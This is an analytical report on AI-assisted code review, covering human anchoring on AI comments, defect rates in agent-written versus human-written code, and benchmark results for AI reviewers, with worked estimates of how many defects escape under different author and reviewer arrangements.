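A better AI reviewer leaves fewer defects for the human to find, but anchoring still affects whether the human finds them. Suppose a change contains 20 defects and the AI finds 18. A reviewer who finds half of the remaining two misses one, while a reviewer who looks only where the AI commented misses both. Anchoring lets through only one more defect in this case, but that doubles the number that escape.

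The experiment has other limits. GPT-4 worked from a one-sentence prompt and saw small, complete programs, whereas current AI reviewers can search a whole repository and run code. The result is also imprecise because each condition had only 24 reviews. The estimated effect of GPT-4's review on the odds of finding a planted issue is almost zero, but the standard error is large enough that the review could have halved or doubled those odds. No known replication uses a 2026 model, and *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026) still cites this experiment when it warns against trusting AI reviews too much.

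A newer experiment shows that the form of an AI's advice affects whether people follow it. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people, about half of them developers, to decide whether to accept nine small Python changes. Participants followed GPT-4o's recommendation 67% of the time when they saw only "accept" or "reject", and 89% when they also saw review comments. When they also got detailed explanations attached to particular lines, they reported the most trust but followed the advice 77% of the time. The drop from 89% was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If the drop is real, it may be because fuller explanations give reviewers more to disagree with.

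Every AI recommendation in this experiment matched the project's own decision, so by that standard it was always right to follow the AI. Gao and colleagues therefore measured how persuasive reasons are, but not whether reasons persuade people to accept mistakes. A fault in the random assignment also made some combinations of changes and conditions more common than others, which may explain part of the difference.

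### Is AI-written code harder to review because it looks right?

Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that agents' faults are especially hard to see. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change probably won't work. But when an agent's change has already passed the automatic checks, nothing tests the reviewer's understanding, so they can approve the change while wrongly believing they understand it. People are generally poor judges of their own understanding, and Spinellis thinks junior programmers are most at risk.

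AI-written code may also have different faults from human-written code. People make mistakes for many reasons, such as a slip or a misunderstanding, and a colleague who thinks differently has a good chance of noticing them. A language model produces the code most likely to come next, so even its faults look plausible. Spinellis adds that automation bias makes people check a machine's work less.

The experiments with labels give little support to that last point. Khojah and colleagues' participants looked longer at code they believed an AI had written, and Singh and colleagues' participants were not clearly more willing to accept a wrong revision when it had an AI label. But these experiments can't test whether faults in AI-written code look more plausible, because they changed only the label.

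*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 people each supervised a coding agent through six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that failed the automatic checks in two others, and had a silent defect that passed them in the remaining two. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. One silent defect was in a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose it, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

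Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had made some effort to check:

| What happened in the 43 failures | Cases |
|---|---|
| **Relied on the automatic checks alone** | 6 |
| **Made only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code** | 23 |
| **Tested for a plausible problem, but the wrong one** | 5 |
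| **Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it** | 5 |
| **Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it** | 4 |

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they caught it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. This is another reason not to dismiss the extra time that Khojah and colleagues observed, although some of the difference here comes from participants having to fix the defects they found.

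These findings fit Spinellis's account of misplaced confidence and his warning about junior programmers. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, yet the less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. These groups were small, with only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

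Dissanayake and colleagues did not compare AI-written code with human-written code, and they designed the defects themselves, so their results are weak evidence about the faults that agents make naturally. People overlook faults in human-written code too. When developers in Tufano and colleagues' study weren't given the complete list of planted issues, they found them all in only 12 of 48 reviews. Success rates in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the kind of defect can matter a great deal.

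A proper test of Spinellis's claim would collect faults that people and agents had made in the same tasks and show them to reviewers without naming the author. No known experiment has done this. Complexity is a simpler explanation for some of the difficulty. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, reviewers accepted more mistakes in more complicated revisions, regardless of who had supposedly written them. They will probably do the same when an agent's solution is more complicated than it needs to be.

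Reviewers may also become less alert after the agent has done good work. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with a visible failure, but in only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence at best, but it agrees with Bainbridge's point that people find it hard to stay alert when little goes wrong.

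Learning about missed defects may help more. Halfway through the experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They did not check more often, but they targeted their checks better and understood the results better. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Suspicion may also have contributed, as one participant said the results made them think there might be a trap in the tasks. On a working project, a reviewer may not learn for months, or ever, that a change they approved was wrong.

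### Who should review first?

Reviewers often like to see the AI's review first. Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, ran a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, where ten employees each reviewed two real pull requests with an AI assistant. The assistant opened one review with a summary and a list of possible problems, and in the other it only answered questions. Most participants preferred starting with the summary and list, especially for large changes or code they didn't know. For familiar code, some preferred to ask questions as needed.

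One participant worried about getting "a bit colored" by the AI's suggestions and missing something else. Another thought that a team that now misses ten issues might miss only two with such a tool. Aðalsteinsson and colleagues did not count defects, so their experiment doesn't show which of them was right. But people most want the AI's opinion first on unfamiliar code, where they are least able to notice what it has left out.

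Tufano and colleagues recommend the opposite order, in which the human reviews first and then sees the AI's comments. The participant who worried about the AI's influence made a similar suggestion. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) also proposes using the AI after a manual inspection. It found that about 40% of the issues raised by ChatGPT but not by human reviewers were meaningful, so somebody has to filter out the rest.

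One argument for having the human review first is that adding the AI's findings afterwards can't reduce the number of real issues found, provided that the reviewer works as carefully as they would alone and doesn't drop a correct finding because the AI missed it. With the figures from Tufano and colleagues' experiment, a reviewer who finds 50% of the issues and then adds the 42% from GPT-4 would end with between 50%, if GPT-4 found nothing new, and 92%, if there were no overlap, or with 71% if the two found issues independently. However, people who know that an AI will check after them may well read less carefully. No known experiment has directly compared human-first with AI-first review.

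Reviewing first also takes more time, since the human may write up problems the AI would have caught in seconds. The team can avoid much of this extra work by giving the AI's comments to the author before anyone else reviews the change. One of the WirelessCar participants thought the assistant would be more useful this way. In the refund example, the programmer would remove the unused currency and fix the SQL injection, and the colleague would then read the corrected function without any comments pointing to particular lines. After submitting their own review, the colleague could look at the AI's comments to check whether any problems remained.

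*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes randomised trials at Meta of a tool that turns a reviewer's comment into a proposed code change for the author. The trials measured review time, not defects. When reviewers could see the proposed changes, they felt responsible for checking them, and reviews took longer. The slowdown disappeared when the team showed the changes to authors but collapsed them for reviewers, who could still open them.

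The same approach can work when an agent writes the code. The developer who asked for the change can have the agent address an AI reviewer's comments before a person reads the result. That person may still assume that the code needs less attention because it has passed an AI review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue among people who review AI-written pull requests. It would be useful for those studies to include pull requests that an AI has already reviewed.

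Reviewers may need guidance before they start on a large change, because the order of the files can affect what they find. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and Çalikli (2022) planted two defects in different files and had 106 participants review them. For one defect, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first. If half the reviewers would find it in the first file, about a quarter would find it in the last. For the other defect, file position made no difference. Review tools commonly list files alphabetically, so a reviewer can miss a bug partly because of its file's name. An AI could put the riskiest files first and hide its comments on particular lines until the reviewer has finished. The reviewer would still depend on the AI's judgement of risk, but would have to look for the defects in each file themselves.

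## Does AI-written code arrive with more defects?

If agents' changes contain twice as many defects as people's, a reviewer who finds half the defects in both will miss twice as many in the agents' changes. Researchers disagree about whether agents' code contains more defects. Some have found 1.7 times as many problems in AI-written changes, some have found fewer bugs, and some have found hardly any difference. They counted different things, and some counted only after review had removed some of the defects.

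### Problems per pull request

The figure of 1.7 comes from CodeRabbit, which makes an AI reviewer of the same name. Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* reports that the company ran automated review on 470 open-source pull requests. It found an average of 10.83 problems per pull request in the 320 that carried a sign of AI co-authorship, and 6.45 in the 150 that it treated as human-written. Logic and correctness problems were about 75% more common in the AI group, security problems about 50% more common, and readability problems more than three times as common. The human group had more spelling mistakes.

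CodeRabbit sells AI review, so it benefits if people believe that AI-written code needs more checking, and it used its own tool to count the problems. In Lin and colleagues' study, about 24% of the CodeRabbit comments that programmers answered described a problem that didn't exist. False alarms wouldn't change the ratio of 1.7 if they were equally common in both groups, but nobody has checked whether they were. The company also inferred authorship, so some of the "human" changes may contain AI-written code.

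CodeRabbit counted 341 critical problems per 100 AI-assisted pull requests and 240 per 100 human ones. An average of more than two critical problems per human-written change suggests that the tool's threshold for "critical" is low. AI-assisted changes had more of nearly every kind of problem, but the share that was critical or major was no higher, at 73% compared with 77% in human changes.

That may be partly because the AI-assisted changes were longer. CodeRabbit counted problems per pull request, and agents often submit large ones. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), a study of code that sets up servers and networks, found a median of 71 changed lines in people's pull requests and between 247 and 302 in agents'. If the AI-assisted changes in CodeRabbit's sample were 1.7 times as long as the others, the number of problems per line would be the same.

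### The same function written twice

Having people and models write the same functions controls for the task. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) took about 507,000 Python and Java functions from open-source projects. They had three models complete each function from its written description and its first line, which names the function and its inputs. They then ran linters and a security scanner on all the versions. The same team added 280,518 C functions in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026).

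| | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Python functions with a linter warning** | 55.5% | 38.7% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| **Java functions with a linter warning** | 34.3% | 35.3% | 69.9% | 27.2% |
| **C functions with a linter warning** | 45.9% | 42.4% | 49.3% | 46.0% |
| **Python functions with a security warning** | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| **Java functions with a security warning** | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
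| **C functions with a security warning** | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

Qwen has the worst score for linter warnings in Python and the best in Java, so the upper half of the table doesn't support a general statement about AI-written code. The security results are more consistent. All three models did worse than people in Python and Java, and the extra warnings mostly came from a few dangerous patterns. The OpenAI model's Python had 13,419 warnings about letting outsiders run commands on the computer, compared with 2,243 in the human code. In C, the human code had the most high-severity warnings, mainly because of buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of the memory it has set aside.

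A warning is not a confirmed defect, and a single rule can distort the totals. About 47% of the warnings on human-written Python came from a rule against using parts of a program marked as internal, but experienced programmers often use those parts on purpose. Without that rule, human-written functions averaged 0.80 warnings and the OpenAI model's averaged 0.62. But the model's functions were only about half as long, so its code had more warnings per 1,000 lines, roughly 92 compared with 62 for human-written code.

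Warnings per function may be the fairer measure because both versions are supposed to do the same thing. That holds only if the shorter version does everything it should, and the researchers did not run the code to check. The models were also at a disadvantage compared with a coding agent because they could not see the surrounding project, and they were old. The OpenAI model used for Python and Java was GPT-3.5, and its code dates from April 2023.

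Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?*, got a more favourable result with GPT-4o. They used the static analyser SonarQube to compare GPT-4o's solutions to Python problems from programming-contest sites with human solutions. GPT-4o's had fewer bugs by this measure and needed less work to fix, but on the hardest problems they sometimes had serious structural faults that the human solutions lacked.

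People who solve contest problems have little reason to write tidy code, so this was an easy standard to meet. When the prompt also included human solutions to the same problem, GPT-4o solved 86% of the problems at the first attempt. A version that the researchers had trained further on contest solutions got fewer severe warnings from the static analyser but solved only 47%, so fewer warnings do not necessarily mean that code works more often.

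### Code that repeats what is already there

Suppose the shop already has a function that counts the days since delivery, and an agent writes its own version for refunds instead of using it. Both work at first, but if the shop later changes how it counts days, somebody has to remember to update both. A reviewer who sees only the diff won't know that the older function exists.

Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, tried to measure this kind of repetition. They used a model to turn each function into a list of numbers, so that functions that do similar things get similar lists even if their wording differs. They then compared every new function in a pull request with every function already in the project, and scored the pull request by its closest match. Agents' pull requests averaged 0.287 and people's averaged 0.153. The two groups had shown almost no difference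 in lines added or in measures of complexity.

All 617 pull requests in this comparison came from one project, crewAI, so the result may reflect that project or the agent its developers prefer. The score also depends on how many functions a pull request adds, since each new function is another chance for a close match. The average of 0.287 is a similarity score, not a count of real duplicates that somebody should have avoided.

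In a larger set of 3,858 pull requests, Huang and colleagues used another model to classify the emotions in review comments. Comments on agents' pull requests were more often neutral or joyful and less often angry or disgusted, though they were also more often sad. Huang and colleagues suspect that agents' code looks plausible enough to make reviewers less vigilant. Comments may also be more neutral because some of them are instructions. About a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests in Duma and colleagues' study were commands to the agent, and commands like "fix the failing test" seldom express much feeling, so a polite comment doesn't show that its writer missed the repetition.

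Other evidence suggests that agents write more code than they need to. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, cites a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extended their own programs. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects.

### What happens after the merge

Instead of relying on warnings, researchers can look at which merged changes people later had to fix or undo. These changes have already been through whatever review the project does, so they are a measure of the defects that escaped review and only indirect evidence of the defects that arrived. If agents' and people's merged code turns out equally buggy, agents may have written equally good code, or they may have written worse code and reviewers removed the extra defects. Some extra filtering does seem to happen, since projects rejected more of the Claude Code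 pull requests than of the others in Watanabe and colleagues' study.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed merged pull requests for 90 days and looked for reverts, which are commits that undo an earlier change. The revert rate was 6.1% for Codex, 14.5% for Devin and 11.5% for people. Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code fell between 10.5% and 12.5%, too close to the human rate to distinguish. Devin's rate was more than twice Codex's, a difference that a single average for AI would have hidden.

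One weakness of Codex's good result is that the human pull requests came from 810 projects that had also received agents' work, while many of the 17,756 Codex merges were in other projects. Kraishan also identified reverts from the messages on later commits to the file each pull request had changed most. In a busy file, a revert found this way may have undone somebody else's work.

This would help explain why the human rate is so much lower in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026), which counted reverted commits. Projects reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of those by people in the same projects. OpenHands, another coding agent, had a higher rate than people did, at 1.38% compared with 1.03%.

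Programmers fix most bugs by correcting the faulty lines rather than reverting the whole change. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) looked for these corrections in Python projects, using 2,275 merged pull requests by agents and the same number by people. The method finds commits whose messages contain a word such as "bug" or "fix", then traces the corrected lines back to the commit that last changed them. If a programmer changed `days < 30` to `days <= 30` with the message "fix refund on day 30", the method would attribute the bug to whoever wrote `days < 30`.

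Tracing software identified agents' pull requests as the source of a bug slightly less often than people's in each of four periods. The difference was statistically significant in only one period, and tiny even then. But the software is unreliable. In an earlier evaluation, only 39% of the commits it flagged had introduced a bug, and it missed a third of those that had. If false positives are equally likely for agents and people, they make the two groups look more similar than they are.

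Khosravani and Mockus used a rougher version of this method on a much larger scale. They took bug fixes made by people and checked who had made the previous commit to the same file. Claude Code had made that commit only a third as often as its share of all commits would predict. This may understate how often Claude Code introduces bugs, because the count leaves out fixes made by agents, and developers who work with Claude Code probably ask it to fix its own bugs. Over half of Claude Code's commits looked like bug fixes, compared with 42% of people's.

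The share of bugs found in AI-written code is informative only if we know how much of the code AI wrote. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, used software that guesses whether a model wrote a piece of code. They linked 10.8% of the known bugs in one collection and 5.6% in another to code that AI probably wrote. Those shares would be low if AI had written a third of the code and high if it had written a fiftieth. By the software's guesses, AI-written code also became less common in the eight projects between 2021 and 2025. Programmers were taking up AI tools in large numbers during those years, which is a reason to doubt the guesses.

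### Easier work or better code?

Kraishan's and CodeRabbit's results conflict on specific points such as password handling. CodeRabbit found nearly twice as many password-handling problems in AI-assisted changes as in people's, including passwords written directly into the code. Kraishan searched for similar patterns and found them in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's. Claude Code was the only agent with a higher rate than people, at 3.3%, but its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people's.

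The two samples differ in size and in who did the work. CodeRabbit's included code that people had written with AI help, whereas in Kraishan's, agents had opened the pull requests themselves. Developers also choose which jobs to give an agent. If they hand over small, well-defined tasks and keep the difficult ones, agents will have fewer bugs and reverts without being better programmers. If they give agents whole features to build while they tidy up old code themselves, the comparison will be biased against the agents.

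An agent can do very different work depending on how developers deploy it. Khosravani and Mockus compared Devin's pull requests with the commits it made directly. New features made up 45% of the pull requests and 21% of the commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. A researcher who sampled only pull requests would therefore be studying a different mix of tasks from one who sampled only commits, even though the agent is the same.

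A later correction doesn't always mean that the original code was bad. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study which found that people modify agents' code less often than human-written code, but that a larger share of those modifications are corrections. People might modify agents' code less often because it needs less attention, or because nobody is building on it.

### Today's agents

The studies of merged code all appeared in 2026 but describe agents from 2025. Kraishan's pull requests end in July 2025, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' end in November. Some delay is unavoidable because a bug may take months to appear, and by then developers are using a newer model.

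In tests, newer models still write insecure code. Kadam tested thirteen current models and found that more capable ones wrote more secure and maintainable code, but not more efficient code. On SusVibes, a set of tasks from real projects, the best agents produced code that worked but was insecure about four times in ten. Reviewers therefore need to look for security holes in agents' code, but without a human rate for the same tasks, there is no way to tell from this result whether they need to look harder than they would in a colleague's.

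Improta and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks. About two thirds of its solutions triggered linter warnings, and about a third triggered security warnings. These rates are much higher than they would be in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only tasks on which at least two of the older models they tested had each triggered three or more warnings. Still, the result shows that a much newer model makes some of the same mistakes.

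Such tests can also overstate how many defects reach a reviewer, because an agent working on a real project runs its code and corrects some of its mistakes first. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined the logs from the development of one program written entirely by AI. In 15 of 105 cases where the agent wrote code, it made an error and fixed it before committing the change. Four of the errors were in the program, eight were in its tests, and three were tests the agent had not updated after a correct change. People also fix mistakes before anyone else sees them, but there is no comparable count of those fixes.

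No known study compares confirmed bugs in code written by 2026 agents and by people doing the same tasks. The 2025 data give little sign that agents' merged code was much buggier than people's, but agents' code may have had more defects before review, which reviewers then caught. Any estimate of how many defects in agents' code get past review therefore has to allow for a range of defect counts before review, including CodeRabbit's figure of 1.7 times the human count and some below the human count.

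## Which arrangement catches more defects?

In the best available test, an AI reviewer found more of the known bugs than the people who had originally reviewed the same code, and together they would have found even more. If AI-written code also has more defects to begin with, far fewer defects get through when AI reviews human code than when humans review AI code. But the test used open-source projects, and AI reviewers did much worse on one company's private code.

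### Testing AI reviewers on confirmed bugs

Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University describe the CRBugBench test in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* Its public part contains 1,000 changes, each with one known bug, from 98 popular open-source projects. Human reviewers pointed out half of the bugs before the merge and missed the other half, which somebody reported later.

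The researchers collected bugs that human reviewers had caught, starting from 1.4 million review discussions. They discarded comments by bots and by the change's author, took a sample from each project, and used a language model to remove remarks about style, naming and other things that weren't bugs. This left 865 bugs that a reviewer had reported and the author then fixed. The AI reviewer gets the same version of the code that the human reviewer commented on.

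The researchers collected bugs that reviewers had missed by tracing each later fix back to the pull request that had last changed the corrected lines, much as Mazloomzadeh and colleagues did. They used that pull request as the test. Because this tracing often identifies the wrong change, a language model checked whether the traced lines had caused the bug. This check cut 1,168 candidates to 736, and 689 remained after the researchers removed those with vague bug reports.

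The researchers then took 500 changes from each group. They checked a sample of 40 bugs by hand, and 37 were real defects that a reviewer could have caught with the information available.

During the test, the AI reviewer works in a copy of the project with all later history deleted. It sees the change and the author's description, but nobody tells it that there is a bug. It writes a list of findings with the most serious first, and three language models from different companies vote on whether any of them describes the known bug. The main score is the share of changes for which the bug appears among the first five findings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best:

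| Findings counted | Bugs that human reviewers caught | Bugs that human reviewers missed | All bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First only** | 48.3% | 36.2% | 42.3% |
| **First three** | 71.2% | 55.4% | 63.3% |
| **First five** | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| **First ten** | 86.0% | 68.6% | 77.3% |

A review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. A programmer who stopped reading after the first finding would learn of only 42% of the bugs, so reaching 71.9% depends on someone reading the rest of the list. The test doesn't measure precision, because a finding about something other than the bug being tested for could be another real bug or a false alarm.

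### Where the human figure of 50% comes from

Half of the bugs in this test are ones that human reviewers caught and half are ones they missed, so human recall had to be 50%.

The even split is reasonable but imprecise. The researchers report that 49.7% of the bugs they mined were found before the merge and 50.3% after, but they drew the two groups from separate pools and filtered them differently. The counts left after the last filter, 865 before the merge and 689 after, would put human recall at 56%. A project with more thorough reviewers would also catch a larger share of its bugs before merging.

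The paper's figure for people and AI together, 82.1%, is also a calculation. Nobody ran a trial in which people reviewed these changes with AI help. The researchers added the bugs that Opus 5 found among the human misses to the 50% that people had caught:

0.50 + 0.50 × 0.642 = 0.821

If people and the AI missed bugs independently of each other, Opus 5 would have found 71.9% of the human misses too, and the total would be 86%:

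0.50 + 0.50 × 0.719 = 0.860

The real total is about four points lower because the bugs people overlook also tend to be harder for the AI to find. Anchoring could lower it further.

The test doesn't include bugs that nobody has ever found. If there were 25 of these for every 100 known bugs, human recall would be 40%, because people missed all 25 by definition. Opus 5's recall would be between 58% and 78%, depending on how many of the 25 it can find, but the benchmark doesn't count those finds. The scores are therefore good for comparing AI reviewers with each other, but less useful for estimating how many bugs remain in a change after review.

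### Where AI reviewers do worse

The AI reviewers scored up to 25.5 percentage points lower on another 800 tests built from two very large private code collections at one company. A reviewer that fell that far from 71.9% would find only 46% of the bugs.

One reason for the drop is that only 22.8% of the company's bugs are visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. To confirm the rest, a reviewer has to know the project, read other files or run the program. But this difference accounts for only about a fifth of the drop. The models may also have seen some of the open-source code during training, perhaps including the later fixes, but they certainly hadn't seen the company's code. If so, the public scores overstate how well the models review code they have never seen.

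AI reviewers also missed more bugs in large changes, changes that mixed several kinds of file, and bug fixes. The researchers suggest that reviewers of a bug fix concentrate on whether it works and pay less attention to what else it might break.

Most of the failures came after the AI had opened the right file. Six leading models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of their reviews and reported something about that file in 80.2%, but described the actual bug in only 56.2%. They mostly read and searched, and ran code in only about 8% of their steps. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the author's description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. The comment "full refund up to and including day 30" above `days < 30` in the refund function might mislead an AI reviewer in the same way.

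Running the code can expose this kind of mistake. When Opus 5 reviewed a change to yt-dlp, a program that downloads videos, it fetched about 25 archived web pages and ran the new code on them. It reported that the code worked on only two of the nine livestream pages it tested.

After adjusting for differences between the changes, the researchers found that people did relatively better than AI on maintainability problems and relatively worse on severe bugs and reliability. That fits the earlier studies in which much of human review was about keeping code easy to work with. However, their way of collecting bugs may exaggerate the contrast. They used later bug reports to identify what human reviewers had missed. Users report crashes much more often than code that is hard to maintain, so the test would seldom include maintainability problems that human reviewers overlooked.

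### How fast the scores are rising

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, found 47.7% of the bugs in the public tests, and Opus 5, from July, found 71.9%. Much of this gain came from reporting more findings, with about six per change for Opus 5 and about two for Opus 4.6. If only the first finding counts, the scores are much closer, at 36% for Opus 4.6 and 42% for Opus 5.

Older models may have left out bugs they could have reported, because the standard instructions told them to mention only important findings. When asked for a comprehensive list instead, Claude Opus 4.8 scored nearly six points higher and cost about 10% more. The same request made almost no difference to Opus 5, which already wrote long lists.

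Opus 5 is the newest model with a published CRBugBench score. Companies have tested newer models on their own code, but those results can't be compared directly with CRBugBench scores. According to CodeRabbit's *GPT-6 Astra review* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra caught about 4% more labelled bugs than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 22% more than Opus 5. On harder reviews involving several files, its lead was 20% over Sol and 33% over Opus 5. These figures imply that Sol beat Opus 5, but on CRBugBench Sol scored 57.3% and Opus 5 scored 71.9%. CodeRabbit used different code, its own instructions and its own definition of a useful finding, so adding 22% to Opus 5's CRBugBench score wouldn't give a valid score for Astra.

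A newer model may also be a better programmer without being a better reviewer. CodeRabbit recommended Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for planning and writing code but kept its existing reviewer. Fable 5 found nearly as many bugs as that reviewer, but its precision wasn't good enough.

The delivery company DoorDash tested combinations of models on 105 cases, giving serious bugs more weight. The highest recall came from a pair in which Kimi K2.6 acted as a "scout" for Fable 5. The pair that DoorDash uses in practice, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, had a weighted recall of 53.6%, compared with 30.7% for GPT-5.5 working without a scout. The two setups used different models, so the gap doesn't show how much the scout helped.

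### Matching human comments

AI reviewers look much weaker in tests that treat human review comments as the correct answers. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) built c-CRAB by turning human comments into automatic tests. They started with 1,313 comments and kept 234 for which they could write a test that failed on the original code and passed once the code's author had addressed the comment.

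The tests used to score AI reviewers come from human reviewers' comments, so the human reviewers score 100%. A coding agent revises the code using an AI reviewer's comments, without seeing the tests. If the revised code passes a test, the AI reviewer has in effect raised the same issue as the human. Claude Code's reviewer passed 32.1% of the tests, Devin's 24.8%, the open-source PR-Agent 23.1% and Codex's 20.1%. All four together passed 41.5%.

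Only 42 of the 234 tests run the code and check what it does. The other 192 inspect the text of the program for a particular change, so an AI reviewer can find a problem and still fail the test. In one case, a human reviewer wanted a database field to accept text of any length. Claude Code's reviewer noticed that the limit of 200 characters was too short, but it suggested 400 and failed the test. The results therefore don't show that AI reviewers miss two thirds of the bugs that people catch.

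Zhang and colleagues also read 92 of the AI comments and judged 84% of them useful. The AI reviewers mostly raised valid points that the human reviewers had not made. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, an older comparison, found a similar pattern. ChatGPT suggested 2.4 times as many changes as the human reviewers but raised only about 10% of the issues they had raised.

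CRBugBench is better for counting escaped defects because it includes only bugs that somebody fixed and accepts any correct description of them. c-CRAB is more relevant to a team that wants to know whether an AI reviewer would make the same requests as its own staff. In early 2026, AI reviewers usually did not make the same requests as human reviewers.

### People and AI reviewing AI-written code

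CRBugBench's changes date from 2015 to 2026, so people probably wrote most of them. The best-known comparison of human and AI reviewers on AI-written code is in an older paper, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024). It describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise ChatGPT's answers.

OpenAI paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and to explain each one. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code. They could run it and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did.

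McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and also to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries. The code samples were short and belonged to no larger project, so the contractors lacked one of a colleague's main advantages, knowledge of the codebase. The result was an early sign that AI could beat paid reviewers at finding bugs in isolated code, but it is poor evidence about code review at work.

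CriticGPT also invented more bugs than people did. Contractors who started from its comments caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer invented ones. They often deleted comments but seldom added their own, so they mainly filtered its output. The 82.1% calculated from CRBugBench is instead based on the assumption that people contribute every bug they would have found by themselves. If reviewers at work behave like these contractors, adding a person to an AI review will improve precision much more than recall.

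### How many defects get through?

With figures for both defect density and recall, it's possible to compare the arrangements. If programmers fix every defect that a reviewer finds, the earlier formula becomes:

escaped defects = defect density × (1 − recall)

This example assumes 10 defects per 100 human-written changes and 17 per 100 AI-written changes, based on CodeRabbit's disputed figure of 1.7 times as many problems in AI-written code. The recall figures come from CRBugBench. All these inputs are illustrative, and the recall figures may not hold for AI-written code.

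| Author | Reviewer | Defects per 100 changes | Recall | Escaped defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human** | Human | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
| **Human** | AI | 10 | 71.9% | 2.8 |
| **Human** | Human and AI | 10 | 82.1% | 1.8 |
| **AI** | Human | 17 | 50% | 8.5 |
| **AI** | Human and AI | 17 | 82.1% | 3.0 |

On these figures, human review of AI code misses three times as many defects as AI review of human code. AI code has 1.7 times the defect density, and human reviewers miss 1.8 times as large a share of the defects, so the two factors contribute about equally.

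The two arrangements let through the same number of defects when AI-written code has about 5.6 defects per 100 changes, since a human reviewer who finds half of those misses 2.8. To reach that rate, agents would have to write code with little more than half as many defects as human-written code. A better human reviewer could also close the gap, but would have to find 83% of the 17 defects in every 100 AI-written changes.

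Adding an AI reviewer to the human one makes more difference than changing the author. It cuts escaped defects in AI-written code from 8.5 to 3.0, almost as low as for human-written code reviewed only by an AI. A human author with both reviewers is still the safest combination in the table.

The ranking is less secure than it looks in the table. If the AI reviewer's recall fell to 46%, as it might on a company's private code, it would miss 5.4 defects in the human-written changes. Assuming human recall stayed at 50%, human reviewers would miss the same number if AI-written code had about 10.7 defects per 100 changes. If agents and people wrote equally good code, human review of AI code would therefore come out slightly ahead.

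Human recall may not stay at 50% for AI-written code either. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people supervising a coding agent fixed only 39% of its silent defects. At that rate, 10.4 of the 17 defects would escape. The tasks were designed to be deceptive, so the rate is probably higher in ordinary work, but nobody has measured it.

Programmers also don't fix everything that reviewers report, so a team that ignores many of its AI reviewer's comments can lose the whole advantage. If programmers fixed only 70% of the real bugs that the AI found, about five of the ten would escape, which is no better than having a human reviewer whose findings they always fix.

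The calculation also counts every defect equally. CRBugBench suggests that AI reviewers do relatively well on severe bugs, so weighting defects by severity might favour AI review more strongly.

### Does AI miss the mistakes that AI makes?

The table leaves out AI review of AI code. If the AI reviewer found 71.9% of the 17 defects, 4.8 would escape, fewer than with human review alone. But an AI reviewer may be worse at finding an AI author's mistakes, especially if both are the same model.

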